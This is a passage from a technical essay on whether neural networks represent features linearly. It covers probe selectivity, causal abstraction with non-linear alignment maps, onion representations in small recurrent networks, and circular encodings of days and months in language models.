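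The vectors for nasal, sonorant and voiced also point in similar directions, because nasals are sonorants and nearly all sonorants are voiced. Adding nasality therefore adds some voicing as well. Because the experiment edited WavLM's last layer, none of the model's own layers had to compute with the edited states. The experiment shows that another network can decode the feature from that layer in graded form, which is evidence that WavLM forms the feature but not that WavLM uses it.

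### Neighbouring phones in one frame

A frame in the middle of a word also carries information about the sounds around it. This creates a possible confusion. If the model simply added a voicing vector for each nearby voiced phone, nobody could tell from the sum which phone was voiced. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, proposed that each position has vectors of its own. They took the middle frame of each phone and computed a voicing vector for the previous phone,

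$$v^{-1}_{\text{voi}}=\mathbb{E}[h\mid \text{previous phone voiced}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid \text{previous phone voiceless}],$$

and similarly for the current and next phones and for those two places away.

In the later layers, analogies using a single frame worked for its own phone and for the phones just before and after it. The success rate was near zero for phones two places away. In every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, cosine similarity was much lower between vectors for different positions than between vectors for the same position.

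That comparison is a weak test, because the vectors for one position include pairs such as "high" and "low" that oppose each other by definition. There is again no random baseline; random vectors in 1,024 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025. Near-orthogonality is still informative here, even if it only matches chance, because it suggests that the frame holds more than its own phone's voicing. Neighbouring sounds tend to agree in voicing, as in "cats" and "dogs", so researchers could guess the previous phone's voicing from the current phone's alone. If they were doing that, the voicing vectors for the two phones would point the same way, and they don't.

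The evidence is weaker for positions two places away. The vectors there are shorter but keep the familiar pattern, with "high" opposed to "low", and Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the success rate misses some of the context. However, low vowels are part of the "not high" group, so the two vectors share data with opposite signs and would have a negative cosine even if the data were pure noise. The way the scores change over time is better evidence. Across one example sentence, they rise and fall in steps that often line up with the boundaries between phones, even for positions two places away.

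The timing is more systematic for adjacent phones. At a change from voiceless to voiced, the score for "next phone voiced" falls and the score for "current phone voiced" rises, and on average the two cross at the boundary that human annotators marked. The positions therefore seem to follow phones rather than a fixed number of milliseconds. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this in their boundary detector by predicting the previous phone's features from the current frame with a linear regression.

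A subspace computed from means should be tested on single frames or words before anyone concludes that the model has learned it. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* reports that even an untrained HuBERT network shows a regular word-timing pattern when averaged over many words, but only the trained network's pattern is consistent enough to find the boundaries of individual words.

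Researchers also need to test the labels they give directions. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) found that models optimised for word recognition have a linear geometry linking English nouns and verbs to their regular inflected forms. This geometry reflects regular relationships between many pairs of words in the vocabulary, which often but not always come from inflection, rather than directly reflecting units of sound or grammar. Someone who found such a direction by comparing singular and plural nouns would naturally call it "plural", and vector arithmetic with it would work for most of the words they tried.

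## The view that linearity is a rule of method

Someone can doubt that models encode features linearly and still insist on linear tools as a rule of method. The worry is that a strong enough tool succeeds whatever the model does, so its success reveals nothing about the model. A model's hidden states usually retain enough information to reconstruct the input. A large network trained on hidden states and parse trees could therefore learn to parse sentences itself, using the hidden states only as a record of the input. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

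### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the worry into a measurement. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. A word keeps its label in every sentence, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call this a control task, and define

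$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose 16 words have fixed hidden states made of four numbers, all 0 or 1, and no two words have the same state. The first number is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. A linear probe and a lookup table can both label all 16 words correctly. Now suppose a separate coin toss decides each word's label instead. The table can fit all 65,536 possible outcomes, so its selectivity is always zero. A linear probe can fit only 1,882 of them. If the tosses happened to give one label to words with an even number of 1s and the other label to the rest, the best linear probe would get 11 words right (69%), for a selectivity of 31 points. A perfect score on nouns and verbs is therefore better evidence about the hidden states when it comes from the linear probe.

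Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and about 22 points higher on the random ones. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer raised its selectivity a lot, while the usual remedy, dropout (switching off random units during training), slightly lowered it. But even the linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags, so it also memorises a good deal.

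The case for linear probes is weaker for syntax. In finding the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two hidden states it compares, scored 89.0% and an MLP scored 92.3%. The MLP did even better on the control task than on the real one, so its selectivity was slightly negative. But when Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, they found that the most accurate were still MLPs, and they concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's syntactic information.

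Selectivity also depends on the hidden states. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. This explanation is sensible, but it means that a control score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. Hidden states in which words are easy to recognise will help with any word-by-word labelling, including a random one. The same problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

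A control task rules out only the shortcut it was built to detect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

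### Linear and non-linear probes for syntax trees

The best-known probe built on this rule is Hewitt and Manning's, which recovers distances in syntax trees. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix $B$ such that, for every pair of words in every sentence,

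$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j).$$

Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own axis. If "barked" is at $(0,0)$, "dog" at $(1,0)$ and "the" at $(1,1)$, the squared distance is 1 between "barked" and "dog", 1 between "dog" and "the", and 2 between "barked" and "the", as the tree requires. The matrix can only rotate, stretch and discard directions.

In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues replaced the inner products in this distance with kernels, functions that act as inner products in another, often higher-dimensional, space. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the kernel probes outperformed linear ones with the same number of parameters, which they take to show that models encode syntax non-linearly. The result does undermine the idea that a non-linear probe must be a bigger one. Whether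 it shows that the encoding is non-linear is less clear. A Gaussian kernel applied to $Bh$, for example, gives the squared distance

$$2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which always rises with the linear probe's distance. For a given $B$, both probes rank the pairs of words in the same order, so linking the closest words produces the same tree. The kernel makes large distances level off, which changes what training pays attention to and may lead to a better $B$. A better tree from such a probe is therefore compatible with syntax that lies in a linear subspace.

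### How a flexible map can align any network with any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues show that distributed alignment search has the same weakness as probing when the search can use non-linear maps, although it seems safer because it alters hidden states and checks the output.

Their framework is causal abstraction. An algorithm, written as a graph of named steps, is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's steps have matching interventions on the network, with the same effect on the output. To find the matching intervention, the researcher uses an alignment map $\phi$, which converts each layer's activations into equally many new numbers and is invertible, so no information is lost. The researcher assigns some of the new numbers to each step, swaps them between inputs, and then applies $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search does this with a rotation, which is linear,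 but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

The theorem says that if $\phi$ can be any invertible map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions (with interventions limited to values that actual inputs can produce):

- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are finite strings of text.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
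- From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one number left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet the second one at random initialisation, if one ignores rounding.

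The proof in effect builds a lookup table of the algorithm's answers into $\phi$. Only countably many activations ever occur, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so $\phi$ can give each activation its own code number and write it in every position. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the first assigned to a step and the second left over. If the base input has code 3 and the source has code 7, $\phi$ turns their activations into $(3,3)$ and $(7,7)$. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives $(7,3)$, which no single input produces. This pair identifies the two inputs, and therefore determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. $\phi^{-1}$ only has to send $(7,3)$ to unused activations from which the network produces that output. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every combination to have its own. The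 swaps therefore match the algorithm perfectly.

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, using reversible neural networks for $\phi$. They began with the small network from the original search, which compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy on swaps fell sharply in the third layer for the two algorithms that compare objects, which suggested that the relevant steps were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. It also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

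The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a text such as "Ann and Bo went to the shop. Bo gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, swaps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. An untrained model does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover this case. The experiment is a stronger objection to flexible maps than the theorem, because here $\phi$ must have supplied the ability to do the task.

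Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate at every checkpoint they tested, including the first, whereas a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This is probably the best evidence for linearity as a rule of method, since only the linear map's accuracy showed that the model had learned something. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn some of the task, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their inclination to favour the linear hypothesis here.

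The result creates what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss whatever the model encodes in another form. But if they allow any map, every algorithm fits, and they have no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a hidden state $R$ and a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech:

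$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the tag without seeing the hidden state, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the number still needed after seeing it. Nobody can compute the second quantity directly, but a probe $q$ has an average loss $H_q(T\mid R)$ that can never be lower. Therefore

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R),$$

and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. Choosing a weaker one on purpose makes the estimate worse. From this standpoint, asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task presents a false choice.

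They also object to control tasks. The best possible solution to such a task is a table of the words seen in training, so seeking high selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, most obviously of words, and it's not clear why a probe should be penalised for it.

They acknowledge that their argument has an awkward consequence. BERT almost certainly gives different hidden states to different sentences. If so, the hidden states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language, not about BERT. To see what context adds, they compared BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best of 50 deep probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a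 gain of 0.16. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse.

In theory BERT cannot be worse, because its hidden states determine the word. A negative gain therefore means that even these probes, with the data available, failed to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define and measure ease of extraction, which they don't attempt. I(T;R) doesn't measure ease of extraction. The question becomes how much information a probe of limited power can extract, so it has to include a restriction on the probe. Their objection still applies to the choice of restriction, because being quick to train and easy to interpret doesn't make linear probes the relevant ones.

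The usual reason for preferring linear probes is that whatever a linear probe can read, a later part of the system can probably read too. Neuroscientists use the same reasoning to justify relating brain recordings to a model's internal features with linear regression. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a dispute over this practice, in which some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider them needlessly restrictive. Both complaints can be right. A linear regression with thousands of inputs and a few hundred stimuli can fit almost anything, as can canonical correlation analysis, yet it may entirely miss a relation that is slightly nonlinear. Knowing that a map is linear is therefore a poor guide to its flexibility unless one also knows its dimensions and how much data it was fitted to.

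### Small multilayer probes and linear probes for speech

Speech studies use both linear and nonlinear probes. Roll and colleagues fitted linear probes, as did Liu and colleagues. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, and repeated the phoneme task without the hidden layer as a check.

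They probed every layer of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at checkpoints throughout training. HuBERT trains on clusters in two stages. The first network uses clusters of simple spectral features, and the second, which starts from scratch, uses clusters of the first network's hidden states. After 250,000 updates each, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 of the first network and layer 9 of the second, with both the MLP and the linear probe. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the average score in the top three layers (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with the MLP and from 0.56 to 0.72 with the linear probe. The move to higher layers therefore does not depend on the MLP's hidden layer. The MLP's advantage also shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, which suggests that the second network's upper layers hold phoneme identity in a more linear form.

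In Roll and colleagues' self-supervised transformers, the best layer for phonemes was on average about 17% of the way up, whereas layer 9 of 12 is 75% of the way up. The type of probe is unlikely to explain this difference, since removing the probe's hidden layer left the best layer at 9. The choice of models, recordings or labels may explain it.

Tanibata and colleagues ran the linear check on only one of their five tasks, and it would have been more useful on another, lexical stress. The data for that task consisted of 600 short clips, while an MLP of this size has nearly 200,000 weights. Testing on held-out speakers guards against some kinds of memorising, but a comparison with a linear probe would have shown whether the result required that much capacity.

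For pitch, in contrast, the MLP probe has an advantage over a linear one. In HuBERT, the share of the variation in pitch that the MLP explained fell from 0.89 in the lowest layer to about 0.69 at layer 8. If a linear probe had shown this fall, the reason could have been that layer 8 encodes pitch along a curve. An MLP can fit a gentle curve, so its lower score makes that explanation less likely.

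A control task for phonemes would need some redesign. Giving each of the 38 phonemes a random label would only rename or merge the classes, so any probe that recognised phonemes would also succeed at the control task. The task would have to assign random labels to something finer, such as each word in the transcript.

### What a principled limit on complexity would look like

One option is to penalise complex probes instead of forbidding them. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. In the example with 16 words, an arbitrary labelling takes 16 bits, one per word. The rule that nouns have a 1 in the first position takes only 3, because there are eight rules of that form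 (four positions, with either value meaning "noun"). A lookup table gains nothing, because its length cancels out its accuracy. Voita and Titov applied the method to an MLP that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, and reported that no tuning for selectivity was needed. The choice of code still has to be justified, because a code that gives linear rules short descriptions favours linear probes from the start.

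The network's own design could justify a limit on the probe's form. In 2022, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed the architectural bottleneck principle, under which a probe that tests what the next layer can extract should have the same form as the component that extracts it. A single neuron in the next MLP starts with a weighted sum, which favours a linear probe, but the MLP as a whole can extract much more. The right limit therefore depends on the component, and for a whole transformer layer that limit is not linearity.

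Geiger and colleagues look to generalisation for a limit on which maps to allow. Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued for a version of the alignment theorem, that under a loose enough mapping almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map meets a minimal definition of implementation, because it gives perfect control in principle, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, finding a price-comparison algorithm inside a model should help to predict the model's answers when the prices are in an unfamiliar currency. They cite work with linear maps that supports this. They also claim that reversible networks could not learn the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. This is true for one algorithm, which copied the first object and stayed near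 50% with every kind of map, but the reversible networks learned the maps for most of the other algorithms almost perfectly.

A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues fits the argument about generalisation better. Accuracy on swaps was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. A lookup table would fail in the same way, and held-out sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. A curved map that worked on new names would also pass this test, so the result is not a reason to prefer linear maps as such.

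Researchers could combine these ideas by finding the simplest map that reaches a set accuracy on new kinds of input, first for the trained network and then for an untrained copy. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two non-linear layers eventually aligned the trained network perfectly, while the untrained one needed at least four. These results are only a starting point because they come from tests on familiar names. Still, a difference of this kind would reflect what the model had learned, because the same maps were available for both networks.

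## The view that linear tools miss curved and magnitude-based representations

A rule in favour of linear tools does little harm if networks store their information where those tools can find it. Critics argue that networks sometimes don't, though some of their examples are more damaging than others. A feature that takes up a plane has no single direction, but it can still have its own linear subspace. Features stored along the same line at different magnitudes don't even have separate subspaces.

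### Storing a sequence by size

Suppose a network has to store two tokens in order, and each can be A or B. It could give each position its own direction. But it could also use one direction for both and write the second token at a tenth of the size of the first. Let A count as 1 and B as $-1$ along the line from B to A, with weights of 1 and 0.1 for the two positions. The four sequences then have these scores:

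| Sequence | Score | Score after subtracting the first token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| AB | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| BA | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| BB | −1.1 | −0.1 |

A threshold at zero is enough to identify the first token, but no threshold can identify the second in all four sequences. The second token alternates between A and B as the score increases, so a threshold gets at most three of the four right. Giving each token its own axis doesn't help. With A at $(1,0)$ and B at $(0,1)$, the states are $(1.1,0)$, $(1,0.1)$, $(0.1,1)$ and $(0,1.1)$, which lie on a straight line in the same order. In the single-score version, however, a decoder that has identified the first token can subtract its contribution, and the sign of the remainder gives the second.

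In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small networks do something like this. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and carry a single hidden state forward, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the network has to reproduce the whole sequence from that one state, and it receives each token it produces as input to the next step. Networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

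Csordás and colleagues started from a linear hypothesis, that each position has its own subspace. They tested it with a version of distributed alignment search that also learned which rotated coordinates belonged to which position. A swap counted as a success only if the network then produced exactly the expected sequence. When this failed on the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally an intervention based on size:

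$$h'=h+s_j\odot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_j=g\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b.$$

Here $e$ is a learned vector for each token, $s_j$ is the scale for position $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. These are the success rates:

| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
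| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two largest networks had learned a linear subspace for each position, but in the two smallest, only the scaled vectors worked. Csordás and colleagues call this format an onion representation because the network must peel off the largest token before it can reach the next.

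The last row alone would not identify the format, since scaled vectors also work on the large networks, apparently because a decaying scale can imitate their linear format well enough. The case for onions in the small networks therefore depends on the linear searches having failed because there were no linear subspaces to find. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output during recall. In those with 64 numbers, subspaces for pairs of tokens worked 95% of the time, so the search can find linear subspaces in a network this small if they exist.

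Flexibility alone, which lets reversible networks align almost anything, probably doesn't explain why the scaled vectors succeeded. For a hidden state of 64 numbers, the intervention has 2,176 learned values, only slightly more than the 2,016 degrees of freedom of a rotation in 64 dimensions. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the two parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

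The networks' gates also fit the explanation. A GRU computes each new state as

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ depends on the new token and the gate $z_t$ determines how much of it to let in. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller size than the one before. In the network with 1,024, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each position with some numbers of its own.

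### What the onion refutes

A linear probe recovered whole sequences from the 64-number networks only 1% of the time, and a multi-layer perceptron only 4%, so a more powerful probe does not necessarily help. The toy example suggests why. Two symbols in nine positions give 512 possible sequences, and the last token changes between each score and the next. A network with one hidden layer would need about 510 ReLUs to follow that pattern along the line. A decoder that subtracts one token at a time needs nine steps, and a probe that Csordás and colleagues built to do this recovered 97% of sequences.

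The onion representation is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the networks use a feature ("the second token is A") that has neither its own direction nor its own subspace. Lee and colleagues' definition of use also excludes features of this kind.

The onion representation is still a sum, however, because the token A in second place adds the same small vector whatever the first token is. In the terms that Garg and colleagues use for superposition, this is linear representation without linear accessibility. The intervention that worked also adds a vector, which is fixed for a given position, old token and new token. Csordás and colleagues took the old token from the input, so they did not have to read it from the hidden state. Linear reading and subspace swapping therefore fail on the onion representation, but a researcher who already knows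 what the state contains can still edit it by addition.

It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. Csordás and colleagues point out that onions suit a sequence read in order, and would not work as a general store that allows access to any item. They found onions only in small networks, but argue that large models also have too few dimensions for their features, which creates a similar pressure to compress. In the small networks, a separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion needs 30 directions at nine sizes. However, a transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one state, because attention gives it access to the state of each earlier token.

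### Circles for days and months

The best-known counterexample in language models themselves is the circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first had to decide when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are statistically independent,

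$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b),$$

or that form a mixture, in which $b$ is zero for a separate group of inputs. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds with one axis each would form a mixture, because a dog of one breed has a zero on the axes of the others. A feature that no rotation or shift can split is irreducible.

Points spread evenly around a circle pass this test. Their two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, and they remain so however the circle is rotated. A feature made of exactly seven points fails the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, which makes the feature a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95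 bits of information under every rotation, and the best narrow band around a line contained 47.5% of the points. This feature is far from a perfect circle, but it is less reducible on both measures than a typical group of features in the same model.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. An autoencoder that must rebuild points around a circle from few active entries tends to learn many directions around it, so someone inspecting the entries one by one may never notice the circle. The researchers linked decoder directions with high cosine similarity, treated each linked group as a cluster, and rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger model,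 also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models compute with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can form a circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

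For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the hidden state for a day to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They moved the state to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually also beat swapping the five main principal components, but that comparison is uneven, because the swap left the rest of the state in place and the original day could still be read from there.

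In a test that is more informative about the shape, Engels and colleagues moved the state in one layer of Mistral to points all over the plane, from the centre to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also repeated the intervention with the autoencoder's plane, which had not been fitted to these questions. At layer 8, this raised the target day's logit (its score before softmax) above the original day's by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect. The autoencoder's plane is less likely to be an accident of fitting because it works in layers for which it was not fitted.

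Positions between the days on the circle are also meaningful. "Very early on Monday" falls on the side of Monday nearer Sunday, and "very late on Monday" falls on the side nearer Tuesday. This makes it less plausible that the circle is just seven unrelated labels that happen to form a ring.

### A circle lies in a plane

Defenders of linear tools reply that the circle still lies in a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this. They revised their paper's title, replacing the claim that not all features are "linear" with the claim that not all are "one-dimensionally linear", and their intervention uses a linear probe to find the circle. The circle does refute the claim that every feature has a single direction.

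Even that much has practical consequences. To move a day forward by a fixed angle $\varphi$, one multiplies its two coordinates by a rotation matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta+\varphi)\\ \sin(\theta+\varphi)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Two days later" is a linear map but not a fixed vector. The seven steps between consecutive days all have different directions and add up to zero, so averaging them to get a vector for "one day later" would give the zero vector. If the number of days also varies, the answer contains products such as $\cos\theta\cos\varphi$, which no linear map of the two inputs can compute. Researchers can use the subspace to locate the feature, but the model needs a non-linear operation to compute the answer from it.

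Numbers add a straight axis to the circle. In *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied the numbers that models use in two-digit addition. Lee and colleagues list the result as a spiral in the last layer of GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple helix that completes one turn every ten numbers would be

$$h(n)=\left(cn,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right).$$

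On such a helix, 27 and 37 have the same position on the circle and differ only in height. Adding ten therefore shifts every number by the same vector, while adding three also requires a rotation. A linear regression can read the size of a number from its height, and a linear classifier can read its last digit from its position on the circle. Someone who tested only the regression would miss the digit and conclude that numbers lie on a line.

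Modell and colleagues (2025) treat curves like these as representation manifolds. On this account, a hidden state can encode both whether a feature is present and which value it has, and the values form a continuous shape. Lee and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that days and months are represented as circles.

If features are manifolds in general, the reply about subspaces needs a limit on the number of dimensions. Any seven points lie in some seven-dimensional subspace, so saying that the days of the week have a linear subspace means little by itself. It is informative that they need only two dimensions. A curve that bends through hundreds of dimensions would also have a linear subspace, but projecting out that subspace would remove a lot of other information, and knowing the subspace would reveal little about the curve.

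Some continuous features don't seem to need a curved representation and can be edited with linear tools. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied verb bias, meaning how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. It found a low-dimensional direction for this bias in steering vectors from large language models, and editing the vectors along that direction systematically shifted which structures the models preferred.

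### Why months might form a circle

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation of the circles that has little to do with calendar arithmetic. They trained small autoencoders on lists of which words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each list has 10,000 entries, one per word, and is 1 where the word occurs and 0 elsewhere. The autoencoder compresses this list $f$ into far fewer numbers and rebuilds it:

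$$\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f+b).$$

Overlap between features can be useful when the words they represent tend to occur together. "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", so the directions of neighbouring months can overlap usefully, because each month is evidence for the next. The usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise that the ReLU has to filter out, which is reasonable if words occur independently. Prieto and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle inside the autoencoder, and got the same circle from a principal component analysis of the word lists, without using a network.

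Overlap can carry most of the information about a word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the list, one autoencoder failed almost completely to reconstruct it. In real passages, it explained more than half the variance in whether the word was present, because words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the same output. A probe that detects "Beatles" in such a network may therefore be detecting the words that usually appear with it.

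This weakens the inference that a model computes with a circle because it has one. A language model might have a circle of months only because of which words occur together, as GPT-2's failure on the calendar questions suggests. However, the interventions on Mistral and Llama are evidence that those models use their circles, and Prieto and colleagues accept that some circles exist because a task needs them. In a network trained on modular addition, where the data contain no such correlations, they found sines and cosines that linear tools could read. Keeping only those coordinates preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them reduced it to 3%. They also found that a network that had learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities used a map of two coordinates, and a linear probe could place cities left out of its fitting data. Both results support the subspace reply, since the networks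 computed with linear coordinates of a curved or map-like shape.

### Words that need a non-linear decoder

The same study also appears to contain many counterexamples. Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear decoder could recover from an autoencoder with 800 hidden units, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half its variance. The linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a non-linear decoder. In a different autoencoder, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance for the months. By this measure, the months were linear even though they lie on a circle, and the non-linear features were mostly words without any memorable geometry.

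The autoencoder's encoder is linear by construction, so the result concerns decoding and not how the network stores words. Linear decoding can also estimate a value poorly and still classify it correctly. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of texts, and its score is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, plus interference of 0.2 or $-0.2$. The best linear prediction from that score explains only 20% of the variance in the word's presence, because the interference affects every text and the word appears in few. Subtracting 0.2, applying a ReLU and multiplying by 1.25 raises this to 94%. But a linear classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, since the score is at least 0.8 with the word and at most 0.2 without it.

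A word can therefore fail this test and still pass a standard linear probe, which also ends in a threshold. The 4,073 words show that linear regression is a poor tool for rare features under superposition, but a linear classifier might still detect those features. The words are not comparable to the onion, where thresholds fail.

### Is there a non-linear causal variable in a large language model?

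In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable through a non-linear representation. They discussed onion representations, which were found in small recurrent networks, and circular ones, which they classed as linear features with more than one dimension. They also mentioned early evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board non-linearly, though a different choice of feature had made the representation linear.

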